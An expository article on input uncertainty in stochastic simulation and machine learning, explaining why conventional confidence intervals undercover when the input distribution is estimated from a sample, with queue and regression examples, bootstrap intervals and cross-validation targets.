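# Confidence intervals for model outputs when the input data distribution is unknown

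## Estimating an expected output when the input distribution is known only from a sample

Input uncertainty is the error in a model's estimated output that comes from having only a finite sample of the model's input data. The term comes from stochastic simulation, the branch of operations research that uses random numbers to imitate systems such as call centres, hospitals and production lines. Machine learning has the same problem under other names, because an algorithm's average error depends on the population its training and test cases come from, and researchers have only a sample of that population. In both fields, the conventional confidence interval treats the sample as if it were the population, so it tends to be too narrow and can miss the true value far more often than its stated level allows.

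### A queue and a regression

A small queue from Barton (2012), in *Tutorial*, shows how large the error can be. Customers arrive at a single server every 1.25 minutes on average, service takes 1 minute on average, both times follow exponential distributions, and the system has room for 20 customers. The analyst wants the long-run average number of customers in the system. This queue is simple enough to have an exact answer. If ρ is the mean service time divided by the mean time between arrivals, here 0.8, then

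L = ρ/(1 − ρ) − 21ρ²¹/(1 − ρ²¹) ≈ 3.805.

Now suppose the analyst does not know the two means but has a sample of 500 service times and another of 500 gaps between arrivals. She fits an exponential distribution to each sample and runs the simulation long enough to make its own randomness negligible. Barton repeated this 1,000 times with new samples each time. In more than a quarter of the repetitions, the estimate was wrong by over 25%, either below 2.8 or above 4.8, and longer simulations would not have improved it.

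A busy queue magnifies small errors in its inputs, so even 500 observations can leave a large error in the output. The average of 500 exponential times has a standard error of about 4.5% of the mean. Raising the mean service time by that much, from 1 minute to 1.045, increases L from 3.8 to 4.6, or 21%.

The second example, from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), *Cross-validation*, is a linear regression with 20 features fitted by least squares to 100 cases. The output of interest is the squared prediction error on a new case. If the linear model is correct, with noise variance σ² and independent standard normal features, this error averages about 1.25σ² over training samples of 100 cases. The average squared error on the training cases is only about 0.80σ², because least squares chose the coefficients to fit those cases. An analyst with real data knows neither σ² nor the distribution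 of the features, so she has to estimate the expected error on new cases from the same 100 cases that trained the model.

### The error identity

Let F₀ be the input distribution, the true but unknown distribution of the data. For the queue, F₀ is a pair of distributions, one for service times and one for the gaps between arrivals. For the regression, it is the joint distribution of features and response. The analyst uses n observations to build an estimated input distribution, F̂. This may be the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observation, or a parametric distribution, such as an exponential, fitted to the data.

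A run is one execution of the model with inputs drawn from some distribution F, and Y is its output. In the queue, a run simulates a long stretch of arrivals, and Y is the average number of customers present. In the regression, a run draws 100 training cases and one further case from F, fits the coefficients to the training cases, and records the squared error on the further case as Y. The expected output θ(F) is the mean of Y over infinitely many runs with F held fixed. Each run's output differs from θ(F) by the run-to-run noise ε, which averages zero. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014) point out in *Advanced Tutorial* that this set-up is very general, since Y may also be an indicator that equals 1 when some event happens, which makes θ(F) a probability.

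The analyst wants θ(F₀) but can run the model only under F̂. Each output she observes is therefore

Y = θ(F₀) + [θ(F̂) − θ(F₀)] + ε.

The term in brackets is the input uncertainty. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Simulation Output Parameters* (Barton and Rhodes-Leader, 2023) calls it extrinsic error, because it originates outside the simulation, and calls ε intrinsic error. Averaging R runs divides the standard deviation of ε by √R but doesn't change the input uncertainty. Only more input data will reliably reduce that, at a rate that depends on how sensitive θ is to its inputs. As Song and colleagues remark, the analyst doesn't need a perfect F̂, only one for which θ(F̂) is close to θ(F₀). But she is simulating because θ is unknown, so she can seldom tell which features of F̂ have to be right.

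The identity assumes that the model's logic is correct, that the sample is representative, and that conditions have not changed since the sample was recorded. If these assumptions fail, an interval that accounts perfectly for the finite sample can still be badly wrong.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval for θ(F₀) is a pair of limits, L and U, from a procedure whose intervals contain θ(F₀) in 95% of repeated samples. Most practical procedures reach this nominal level only approximately, so He, Lam and Yan (2026), in *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*, require the probability that L ≤ θ(F₀) ≤ U to approach that level as n grows. The probability is over the random draw of the data and any random numbers the procedure uses, while θ(F₀) is fixed. Once computed, an interval either contains the target or does not. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) illustrates this with 100,000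 simulated experiments using a procedure with 50% coverage, in which 49,998 of the intervals contained the target and the rest did not.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target. An interval undercovers when this share is below the nominal level and overcovers when it is above. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, had a strict standard, under which coverage equals the nominal level exactly, and a looser one, under which coverage is at least that high. Overcoverage is less serious than undercoverage because it meets the looser standard, but *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) notes that this standard is less well known, so people sometimes treat the two faults as equivalent. Intervals that overcover are usually wider than necessary, and a wide enough interval is useless however often it contains its target.

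Researchers cannot check coverage directly with one real data set and an unknown target, so they choose an F₀ for which they can compute θ(F₀), by formula or by a very long simulation. They then repeatedly draw n new observations from F₀, compute the interval without using their knowledge of F₀, and record whether it contains θ(F₀).

Barton and Schruben (2001), in *Resampling Methods for Input Modeling*, used empirical distributions to simulate a single-server queue with room for ten customers, where the true average time in the system is about 3.04. Their hypothetical analyst had 100 service times and 100 gaps between arrivals, made ten runs of 5,000 customers each, and computed the textbook 90% interval from the ten averages. One such interval ran from 3.66 to 3.88. Over many repetitions, the intervals missed the true value about 79% of the time instead of the intended 10%. When the runs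 used the true distributions, the same formula missed at the correct 10% rate. With the empirical distributions, the intervals reflected only the scatter of runs around θ(F̂), the expected output under those distributions, which was usually some way from the true value θ(F₀).

Measured coverage is an estimate. If a procedure has true coverage c and the researcher repeats the experiment N times, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/N). At 95% coverage and 100 repetitions this is 2.2 percentage points, so a procedure with the correct coverage can easily measure 91% or 99%. The standard error falls to 0.7 points with a thousand repetitions and 0.2 with ten thousand. Barton applies the same reasoning to a published coverage of 93% for a nominal 90% interval. With only 200 repetitions, the margin of error was about 4 points either way, too large to establish overcoverage.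 *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reports that 93 of 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* did not mention the sampling error of their results. Measured coverage also applies only to the F₀, n and model used in the experiment, however many repetitions the researcher runs. Barton and Schruben themselves warn against generalising from a few simple queues.

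### The bootstrap

If the analyst could record 500 new service times and 500 new gaps a thousand times, the spread of the resulting estimates would measure the input uncertainty directly. She cannot do this, and if she had the extra data, she would do better to pool them into one large sample. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap, which draws the new samples from F̂ instead of F₀.

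Suppose the recorded service times are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes, and θ is the mean service time, so the estimate from the data, θ̂, is 4 minutes. A bootstrap sample consists of five values drawn at random from this list, with each value put back before the next draw. Three such samples might be 2, 10, 1, 2, 4, with a mean of 3.8; 10, 3, 10, 4, 1, with a mean of 5.6; and 1, 3, 2, 2, 4, with a mean of 2.4. The means differ because the samples repeat some recorded values and omit others. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered samples, few enough to list in full, and their means have a 5% quantile of 2.0 minutes and a 95% quantile of 6.6. Realistic sample sizes give too many bootstrap samples to list, so analysts draw perhaps 1,000 at random.

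Efron's idea is that the resampled estimates scatter around θ̂ roughly as θ̂ scatters around θ(F₀). Two common methods turn this into an interval. Let q(p) be the p-quantile of the resampled estimates and 1 − α the nominal level.

- The percentile interval runs from q(α/2) to q(1 − α/2).
- The basic interval runs from 2θ̂ − q(1 − α/2) to 2θ̂ − q(α/2).

For the five service times, the 90% percentile interval is 2.0 to 6.6 minutes and the 90% basic interval is 1.4 to 6.0 minutes. They have the same width but extend farther on opposite sides of θ̂. The basic interval follows directly from Efron's analogy. If resampled estimates tend to overshoot θ̂ by up to 2.6 minutes, then θ̂ may have overshot the true value by as much, so the interval should extend 2.6 minutes below θ̂. The percentile interval instead extends 2.6 minutes above θ̂, which seems to be the wrong direction.

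The percentile and basic intervals coincide when the resampled estimates are symmetric around θ̂. When the estimates are skewed, an increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, may make them symmetric. The percentile interval is justified because it comes out the same whether or not the analyst applies this transformation first, so she doesn't need to know which transformation it is. It also always stays within the range of possible values, whereas the basic 99% interval for the five service times starts at −0.4 minutes, which is impossible for an average service time. Barton and Rhodes-Leader consider the percentile interval less vulnerable to skewness, though both intervals can go wrong, for reasons that depend on the shape of the output's distribution.

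The bootstrap is hardly necessary for a mean, which has a standard formula, but it is useful when θ has no such formula. In the queue example, the analyst resamples the 500 service times and the 500 gaps separately, runs the simulation on the resampled inputs, and treats the output as one resampled estimate. In the regression example, she resamples whole cases, so that each response stays with its own features, and refits the coefficients each time. Unlike the example with five numbers, the queue simulation also adds run-to-run noise to each output, which widens the spread unless the runs are long.

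The resampling described so far is nonparametric, meaning that F̂ is the empirical distribution. In parametric resampling, the analyst first fits a family of distributions to the data and then draws new samples from the fitted member. An exponential distribution fitted to the five service times has a mean of 4 minutes, and about 8% of the values drawn from it exceed 10 minutes, the longest time on record. Nonparametric resampling can never produce such a value. If the family is right, parametric resampling helps because the analyst has fewer unknowns to estimate. There are sometimes good grounds for choosing a family; for instance, arrivals that result from many people's independent decisions tend to follow a Poisson process. If the family is wrong, the error remains however much data the analyst collects, and resampling from the fitted family will not reveal it. Barton and Rhodes-Leader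 object that most common families allow arbitrarily large values, which real systems do not produce, and that the exponential density keeps rising as the service time approaches zero, unlike the density of real service times.

### Early work

Statisticians were the first to study this problem, when estimating prediction error. In 1979, Efron used the bootstrap to estimate how often a linear classification rule would misclassify new cases. In *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (1983), he explicitly treated the training set as a random sample from an unknown distribution F and compared a rule's true error rate with its apparent error rate, the share of its own training cases that it gets wrong. In one experiment with 14 training cases and two predictors, the true rate exceeded the apparent rate by 0.096 on average, making it about 1.36 times as high. Efron mainly wanted a better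 estimate of the error rate for the training set at hand and did not yet try to put an interval around it.

In simulation, work on this problem dates from the 1992 Winter Simulation Conference, where, as Barton recalls, Lee Schruben raised it in discussion and proposed a method close to the bootstrap. Barton and Schruben (1993), in *Uniform and bootstrap resampling of empirical distributions*, applied two resampling schemes to a single-server queue and recovered components of variance that an analyst misses by treating the empirical distribution as the true one. Cheng and Holland (1997), in *Sensitivity of computer simulation experiments to errors in input data*, studied parametric inputs and showed that, under general conditions, uncertainty about the parameters and randomness within the simulation contribute separately to the total variation. They also compared a classical method of measuring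 that variation with the parametric bootstrap on models of computer networks. The classical method needs a sensitivity coefficient for every unknown parameter, so its computing effort grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The parametric bootstrap avoids this growth and became competitive on a network of 30 nodes.

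## What the interval is supposed to cover

In the previous section, the target of every interval was θ(F₀). In practice, people often leave the target unstated, and an interval with correct coverage of one quantity can miss a closely related one most of the time. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 interval methods for prediction error in machine learning and notes that researchers often propose such methods without formally specifying what the interval should cover.

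### Four targets

Two of the possible targets, θ(F̂) and θ(F₀), are already familiar from simulation. The other two come from machine learning. Suppose an algorithm turns a training sample D of n cases into a trained model f̂, and let ℓ(f̂(X), Y) be the loss, such as the squared error, when the model predicts the response Y from the features X. The risk of the model is its average loss on new cases from F₀, with the training sample held fixed:

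R(f̂) = E[ℓ(f̂(X), Y) | D].

The expected risk of the algorithm is the average of this risk over training samples of size n:

Rₙ = E[R(f̂)].

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues use "generalization error" for both. Others use it only for the risk, which is also called "out-of-sample error" and "extra-sample error", according to *Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data* (2024). The name therefore rarely identifies the target, so a reader has to look for the formula.

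| Target | What stays fixed | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| θ(F̂) | The estimated input distribution | Whether to make more simulation runs |
| θ(F₀) | The true input distribution | How many servers to hire for future customers |
| R(f̂) | The trained model | Whether to deploy this model |
| Rₙ | The algorithm and the training size | Which algorithm to recommend for new samples of size n |

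Both machine-learning targets are θ(F₀), but with different definitions of a run. In the regression example, a run drew 100 training cases and one test case, so θ(F₀) was the expected risk R₁₀₀. If the analyst instead keeps her fitted coefficients fixed and draws only the test case in each run, θ(F₀) is the risk of her fitted model.

An interval for θ(F̂) is useful for judging whether the simulation has run long enough, but it can mislead someone making a real decision. *Robust Output Analysis with Monte-Carlo Methodology* (Vahdat and Shashaani, 2022) gives an example in which a manager restocks whenever inventory falls below 20 units and must choose whether to order up to 40, 45, 50 or 55. The true expected costs are 175, 186, 191 and 195, so 40 is the best choice. Vahdat and Shashaani fitted a Poisson distribution to ten recorded demands, simulated each policy, and computed conventional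 intervals from the variation between runs. These intervals suggested that 45 was the cheapest. True demand was not exactly Poisson, so fitting the wrong family may have contributed to the error, and a single data set cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

### Validation uncertainty and training uncertainty

To estimate prediction error, an analyst has to test a model on cases it was not trained on. She can hold out some of her data once, or she can use K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. Let R̂ be the average test loss, R̄ the average risk of the models she trained, and m the number of training cases for each model. With a single split there is only one model, so R̄ is just its risk. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues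 divide the error of R̂ into two parts:

R̂ − Rₘ = (R̂ − R̄) + (R̄ − Rₘ).

The first part, validation uncertainty, comes from the finite test data. The second, training uncertainty, comes from the finite training data, since another training sample would have produced a better or worse model. For stable methods such as linear regression, validation uncertainty usually dominates. If the analyst in the regression example trains on 90 cases and tests on the other 10, the validation part has a standard deviation of about 0.58σ² and the training part only about 0.10σ².

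A large test set reverses this. Suppose the analyst trains on 100 cases and tests on 10,000 new ones. She bootstraps the test losses to get a 95% interval, which extends about 0.035σ² either side of the average loss. This interval is sound for the risk of her model, because the model is fixed and only the test cases are random. However, the risks of models trained on different samples of 100 have a standard deviation of about 0.09σ² around R₁₀₀, and the interval does not account for this variation. It therefore contains R₁₀₀ only about 30% of the time. With a million test cases, that falls to about 3%, because the interval narrows around the risk of one particular model. To measure the variation between models, the analyst would have to refit the coefficients on different training samples.

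### When risk and expected risk nearly coincide

The width of a typical interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the gap between R(f̂) and Rₙ shrinks faster, it hardly matters for large n which of the two the interval is meant to cover. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues state that this happens when the algorithm's risk converges faster than 1/√n, as it does for squared error and a class of models of fixed complexity. In linear regression with a fixed number of features, each coefficient has an error of order 1/√n, but the risk depends on the squares of these errors, so its variation is only of order 1/n. With 20 features and equal numbers of training and test cases, the training part of the error is about half as large as the validation part at n = 100 and less than a twentieth as large at n = 10,000.

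O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the same effect to individual cases. Each case influences a cross-validation estimate once through its own loss when it is in the test fold, and again through the models it helps to train. To a first approximation, the variance of the K-fold estimate is

(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n,

where σ_V² is the variance of the first influence, σ_T² the variance of the second, and γ their covariance. A formula that treats the trained model as fixed keeps only σ_V². This is enough when the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, since a small shift in the parameters near the minimum barely changes the expected loss. It is therefore enough for logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and judged by log-loss. It is not enough if the analyst judges the same regression by the Brier score, the mean squared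 difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, because the fitted parameters do not minimise that score.

Another condition for the two targets to coincide is stability. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define β as the average absolute change in the loss on a new case when the algorithm loses one of its n training cases. For any deterministic algorithm, they prove that

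E|R(f̂) − Rₙ| ≤ 2nβ.

The two targets therefore merge if β shrinks faster than 1/n. Luo and Barber add that even relatively simple algorithms are often too variable to meet this condition. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues give the example of random forests with many features, which usually don't converge fast and can have a substantial gap between risk and expected risk.

The gap can also persist in linear regression if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases. Bates and colleagues show that the model's risk then varies around Rₙ by an amount of order 1/√n, the same order as the error of the cross-validation estimate. They also show that an analyst cannot use cross-validation to learn whether her own model came out better or worse than average. In least squares with normal noise of constant variance, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, given the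 features. The model's risk depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. If a colleague recorded new responses for the same 100 sets of features, cross-validation on the colleague's data would therefore estimate the risk of the analyst's model just as well as cross-validation on her own.

This result is usually less damaging than it sounds. In the regression example, the cross-validation estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 0.20σ² around its mean. The risk varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.09σ², which raises the typical error to about 0.22σ², so an interval for the risk needs to be only about 10% wider than one for the expected risk. In their benchmark, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues likewise found that each method covered the two targets at similar rates.

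### Training size is part of the target

The subscript in Rₙ matters because most algorithms improve with more data. In the regression example,

Rₙ = σ²[1 + 20/(n − 21)],

which is 1.25σ² for 100 training cases, 1.29σ² for 90, 1.34σ² for 80 and 1.69σ² for 50. An analyst with 100 cases who uses ten-fold cross-validation is therefore estimating R₉₀, and one who trains on half of her data is estimating R₅₀. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, cross-validation typically overestimates the error at the full sample size for this reason. The complete error has a third part:

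R̂ − Rₙ = (R̂ − R̄) + (R̄ − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − Rₙ).

The last part is a fixed number, so it adds nothing to the scatter of the estimates. An interval whose width comes from that scatter therefore does not account for it.

The difference between the cross-validation estimate and the error of a model trained on all the data is often small. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports an experiment with a linear model, ten features and 90 cases, of which 80 were used for training in each split. The cross-validation estimate of the mean absolute error averaged 0.859, while models trained on all 90 cases had an average error of 0.851. This difference was negligible compared with the variation in the estimate.

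Whether the difference Rₘ − Rₙ stays small as the data grow depends on the algorithm. With a fixed number of features, it typically shrinks like 1/n, faster than the interval narrows. If the number of features grows with the number of cases, the difference may not shrink at all. Going from 100 cases and 20 features to 1,000 cases and 200 features leaves the difference between R₀.₉ₙ and Rₙ at about 0.036σ², while the interval becomes about a third as wide. Bates and colleagues point out that using more folds as n grows reduces the difference, since each model then trains on a larger share of the data.

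Decision trees and random forests keep improving with more data, so a larger sample can reduce the coverage of their intervals. When Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues trained these algorithms on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest, coverage of the full-sample targets fell as n increased, while coverage of the risk at training size 2n/3 remained stable. The intervals worked properly for a model trained on two-thirds of the data, but people seldom intend to use that model.

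### Targets that change with the sample

A confidence interval normally has a fixed target, but some intervals based on cross-validation have a target that depends on the data. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that, under certain stability conditions, their interval has asymptotically exact coverage of the K-fold test error, which is the average risk of the K models from one round of cross-validation:

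R̄ = [R(f̂₁) + … + R(f̂_K)]/K.

A new sample, or a new division of the same sample into folds, produces different models and a different R̄. Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, calls R̄ a "natural and popular target" and interprets it as the expected loss from predicting with one of the K models chosen at random. Analysts usually discard the K models and train a final one on all n cases instead, and R̄ is not the risk of that model.

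An interval for R̄ only has to account for validation uncertainty, R̂ − R̄. It can cover R̄ in 95% of samples and still cover Rₙ less often, because it does not account for training uncertainty or the difference in training size. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves separate central limit theorems for the random target, R̄, and the fixed target, its mean. The second theorem is harder to prove because it also has to describe how R̄ varies around that mean. The fixed target is still the expected risk at the smaller training size.

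Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call such substitutes proxy quantities. Among practical methods, they found only two works that proved asymptotically exact coverage, and all of the results were for a proxy, either a random target or the risk or expected risk at a training size below n. They argue that a fair comparison should measure each method's coverage of the quantity it can reasonably be said to cover, and they don't consider the other methods invalid for lack of a proof. An analyst who relies on one of these proofs still has to consider how far the proxy is from the quantity she needs. The difference is minor for a stable algorithm with many folds but can be large for a random forest trained on half of the data.

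### One model or the algorithm

The argument for covering the risk is that users deploy one fitted model. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model will use that model, not the others that different training samples might have produced. If the model is unusually poor, the algorithm's good average performance does not help the hospital's patients. The risk is also easy to estimate when separate test data are available, since an ordinary interval for a mean is enough.

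The expected risk matters in research because a researcher who introduces a new algorithm and tests it on one data set is implicitly claiming, as Luo and Barber put it, that it will do better on other data sets too. They criticise papers that say logistic regression performs well on some problem after testing only one fitted model on held-out data. Vahdat and Shashaani make a similar point by comparing training one model to making one simulation run, which gives a poor estimate of an average. The expected risk is also the relevant quantity for an organisation that will regularly retrain its model on new samples of about the same size.

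Most researchers on this question accept both targets and object only to using them interchangeably. The harder disagreement is about what an analyst can do with limited data. Someone who wants the risk can hold out test cases, but that leaves fewer for training. If she later refits the model to all of her data, the interval applies to the earlier model. Bates and colleagues find that cross-validation estimates the expected risk more accurately than the risk, yet they designed their own intervals for the risk because they could estimate the mean squared error around it and did not know how to do so for the expected risk.

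Someone who wants the expected risk faces a stricter limit. Luo and Barber consider tests that can run an algorithm on any data but cannot inspect how it works, and require the false-positive rate to hold for every algorithm and every distribution. Suppose two labels are equally common, and an analyst with n + 1 cases wants to establish that an algorithm trained on n cases beats random guessing. With a false-positive rate of 5%, no such test has more than about a 10% chance of success, even if the algorithm always predicts correctly. The chance becomes high only when the data set is many times larger than n. Assuming that the algorithm is stable removes the limit only if it is so stable that the risk and the expected risk are nearly equal.

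Comparing two algorithms brings a further difficulty, even when the target is only the average difference in risk between the models trained on each fold. If both algorithms converge to the same predictions, the difference between their losses shrinks towards zero, leaving mostly noise from the training samples. Fava shows that the dependence between folds then need not fade as n grows, so conventional intervals can undercover in the situation where a researcher wants to know whether two algorithms differ.

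## How a finite input sample adds variance, and what ignoring it costs

Run-to-run noise and input uncertainty contribute separately to the variance of an estimate. An analyst who knows the size of each can work out how often a conventional interval will miss the true value, and whether more runs or more input data would help.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the analyst fits F̂ to her data, makes R independent runs and averages their outputs to get Ȳ. With F̂ held fixed, Ȳ has mean θ(F̂) and variance σ²(F̂)/R, where σ²(F̂) is the variance of a single run. By the law of total variance, the overall variance of Ȳ is the average of this conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean:

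Var(Ȳ) = σ²/R + V².

Here σ² is the average of σ²(F̂) over repeated input samples, and V² = Var[θ(F̂)] is the input variance, which is how Song and colleagues formally define input uncertainty. V² depends on the data and the model but not on R.

All the runs share the same F̂, so if the recorded service times happen to be long, every run simulates a slow server and tends to give an output that is too high. Over repeated input samples, the outputs of any two runs therefore have covariance V², and averaging the runs does not remove this shared error. The scatter of the runs around their average estimates only σ², so the conventional standard error, s = σ/√R, leaves out V.

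Whether a random quantity in a simulation counts as noise or as input uncertainty depends on the real system. *Input Model Uncertainty* (Henderson, 2003) illustrates this with two shops. A bakery's arrival rate changes from day to day according to a known gamma distribution. A wine shop's arrival rate is the same every day but unknown, and the same gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about it. For the bakery, the analyst draws a new rate for each simulated day, and simulating more days averages the variation away. If she does this for the wine shop, her average converges to the mean performance over all the rates the shop might have. The confidence interval around that average shrinks toward zero width as she simulates more days, even though she has learned nothing about the shop's actual rate.

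### One observation's share of the error

The size of V² depends on how much each observation moves θ(F̂). To measure this, take a small weight ε away from F₀ and put it on a single value x. The influence function g(x) is the rate at which θ changes as ε increases from zero:

g(x) = d/dε θ((1 − ε)F₀ + εδₓ) at ε = 0,

where δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. Averaged over F₀, g is zero. The empirical distribution puts weight 1/n on each observation, so to a first approximation

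θ(F̂) ≈ θ(F₀) + [g(X₁) + … + g(Xₙ)]/n.

This is an average of n independent terms, which gives

V² ≈ Var[g(X)]/n.

The input standard deviation V therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data.

Consider a model so simple that each run just adds up T service times, drawn independently from a distribution with variance v. The expected output is T times the mean service time, so g(x) is T times the difference between x and that mean. The input variance is T²v/n, the variance from run noise is Tv/R, and their ratio is

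V²/s² = RT/n.

The ratio of input variance to run variance is the number of simulated service times divided by the number of recorded ones. An analyst who records 500 service times and simulates 50,000 has an input variance 100 times her run variance. The ratio is seldom this simple in realistic models, but it shows why faster computers make the problem worse. They have made it much easier to simulate customers, while recording real ones takes about as much effort as before.

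Lam and Qian (2018), in *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this to any model that makes a fixed number of draws per run. To find g(x), the analyst fixes one draw at x, averages the output over the other draws, and subtracts θ(F₀), then repeats this for every draw in the run and adds up the results. If the output's moments satisfy mild conditions, the error in the approximation to V² is of order 1/n².

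### The loss of coverage

When n and R are large, Ȳ is approximately normal with mean θ(F₀) and variance s² + V². The conventional 95% interval is Ȳ ± 1.96s, which contains θ(F₀) when Ȳ is within 1.96s of it. Dividing by the true standard deviation of Ȳ gives

coverage = 2Φ(1.96s/√(s² + V²)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| V²/s² | True standard error divided by s | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
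|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 67.3% |
| 24 | 5 | 30.5% |
| 99 | 10 | 15.5% |

A small V reduces coverage only slightly. Coverage is still 92% when V is half as large as s, and it falls to 83% when V equals s.

Adding runs moves the analyst down the table, because s² shrinks in proportion to 1/R while V² stays the same. If the ratio V²/s² is 3 with 100 runs, it is 24 with 800 runs and 99 with 3,300. The estimate's variance falls from 4V²/3 towards V², but the interval narrows much faster than the error. Once V is several times as large as s, coverage is about 1.56s/V, so quadrupling the runs halves it. With unlimited runs the interval shrinks to the single point θ(F̂), which almost never equals θ(F₀), so the experiment gives a very precise result for the wrong system, as Henderson explains.

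The same formula explains the 30% coverage of the expected risk in the previous section, where an analyst tested one trained regression on 10,000 new cases. The standard deviation between models was about five times the standard error from the test cases, which corresponds to the third row of the table.

### A busy queue

Take the single-server queue from the beginning, but without the limit of 20 customers. Customers arrive at a rate of λ = 0.8 per minute and the server works at a rate of μ = 1 per minute. The mean time a customer spends in the system is

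W = 1/(μ − λ) = 5 minutes.

The analyst estimates each rate from 500 observations. The estimates have standard deviations of about λ/√500 = 0.036 and μ/√500 = 0.045. The delta method multiplies each error by the derivative of W with respect to that rate, which is 1/(μ − λ)² = 25 for the arrival rate and −25 for the service rate. Hence

V² ≈ 25² × (0.64/500 + 1/500) = 0.80 + 1.25 = 2.05,

and V is about 1.43 minutes, or 29% of the true mean.

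Influence functions give the same result by measuring how each observation affects the estimate. For a service time of x minutes, g(x) = 25(x − 1), with variance 625. For a gap of x minutes between arrivals, g(x) = −16(x − 1.25), with variance 400. Dividing both variances by 500 gives 1.25 and 0.80 again. A four-minute service time raises the estimate of W by 25 × 3/500 = 0.15 minutes.

These figures assume that the analyst knows both distributions are exponential. If she instead uses the empirical distribution of the service times and keeps the exponential gaps, the influence function becomes 17(x − 1) + 2(x² − 2). The squared term gives very long service times more influence, but the variance rises only from 625 to 641.

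Now suppose she simulates about 200,000 customers, enough to reduce the run-noise standard error to 0.1 minutes. Her 95% interval extends 0.2 minutes on either side of the estimate. The ratio V²/s² is 205, so the interval contains the true mean only about 11% of the time. If her data gave an estimate of 6.4 minutes, an ordinary error of one standard deviation, she would report an interval from 6.2 to 6.6. An interval that accounted for V would extend 2.8 minutes on either side.

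The normal approximation is rough for this queue. When the gap between the two estimated rates is one standard deviation too wide, the estimate of W is 3.9 minutes, and when it is one standard deviation too narrow, the estimate is 7.0. The estimates are therefore skewed and, on average, too high. In about one sample in 5,000, the estimated arrival rate exceeds the estimated service rate and the fitted queue grows without limit, so θ(F̂) has no finite variance and 1.43 describes only the spread of typical samples. The poor approximation hardly affects the 11% figure, which depends on how often the estimate falls within about 0.2 minutes of the truth, where the linear approximation is accurate. It matters more for the wide interval, whose upper limit should be farther from the estimate than its lower limit.

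Queues fitted to small samples are much more likely to be unstable. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, studied a network of four stations in which the busiest server was occupied 80% of the time. They resampled the input data and checked whether each resulting network was stable. With 50 observations of each input, an average of 44% of the resampled networks were unstable. The average fell to 2.3% with 500 observations and to zero with 5,000.

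Busy queues are an extreme case, as Henderson acknowledges about his own example, in which 9 customers arrive per hour, the server can handle 10, and the average time in the system is one hour. Even if the analyst knows the service rate exactly, V is about 9/√n hours. To reduce it to 0.1 hours, she needs to record 8,100 gaps between arrivals, which takes about 900 hours. V is smaller in less busy systems. If the arrival rate in the first queue were 0.5 per minute instead of 0.8, V would be 0.2 minutes, or 10% of the 2-minute mean.

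### Measured coverage

Barton and Schruben ran their experiment on ten-customer queues with samples of 50, 100 and 500. According to Song, Lam and Barton (2024), in *A Shrinkage Approach to Improve Direct Bootstrap Resampling Under Input Uncertainty*, nominal 90% intervals had coverage as low as 20% when the input distributions came from samples of 500. Barton, Lam and Song (2018), in *Revisiting Direct Bootstrap Resampling for Input Model Uncertainty*, describe coverage at that sample size more strongly, as "no better than 20%".

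The variance formula roughly agrees. For the queue with an arrival rate of 0.7 and a service rate of 1, the delta method gives V ≈ 0.41 with 500 observations of each input. The example intervals in the 2001 paper imply a run-noise standard error of 0.05 to 0.06, so coverage should be between 16% and 21%. But the paper's text gives almost the same coverage, 21%, for samples of 100, where the formula predicts less than 10%. Five times as much data should have made a clear difference, so one of the two figures may belong to another sample size.

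Coverage was generally better, though still well below 90%, when Barton and Schruben replaced the exponential service times with times uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. The influence function would lead us to expect the improvement, because the uniform times have the same mean but only a twelfth of the variance, so a sample of the same size estimates their mean much more precisely.

### More data or more runs

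Adding V² to the formula for the standard error gives the interval

Ȳ ± 1.96√(s² + V²),

which has approximately correct coverage when n and R are large. The analyst has to estimate V², usually by resampling her data. If the interval is too wide to be useful, the two variances also tell her what to do about it.

In the queue example, s is 0.1 and V is 1.43, for a total standard error of 1.435 minutes. Four times as many runs would reduce the total to 1.433, while four times as much data would reduce it to 0.72. She has already made far more runs than she needs. With about a twentieth as many, s would be a third of V, and the total would be only 5% larger than V.

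Xie and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of V to the total standard error. If it is close to 1, the analyst should collect more data if she can. If it is small, more simulation will help, and in between she needs both. Song and colleagues instead use γ = V/s. Either ratio can be computed from the other, but γ is more convenient for correcting an existing interval, since multiplying the interval's width by √(1 + γ²) accounts for the input variance.

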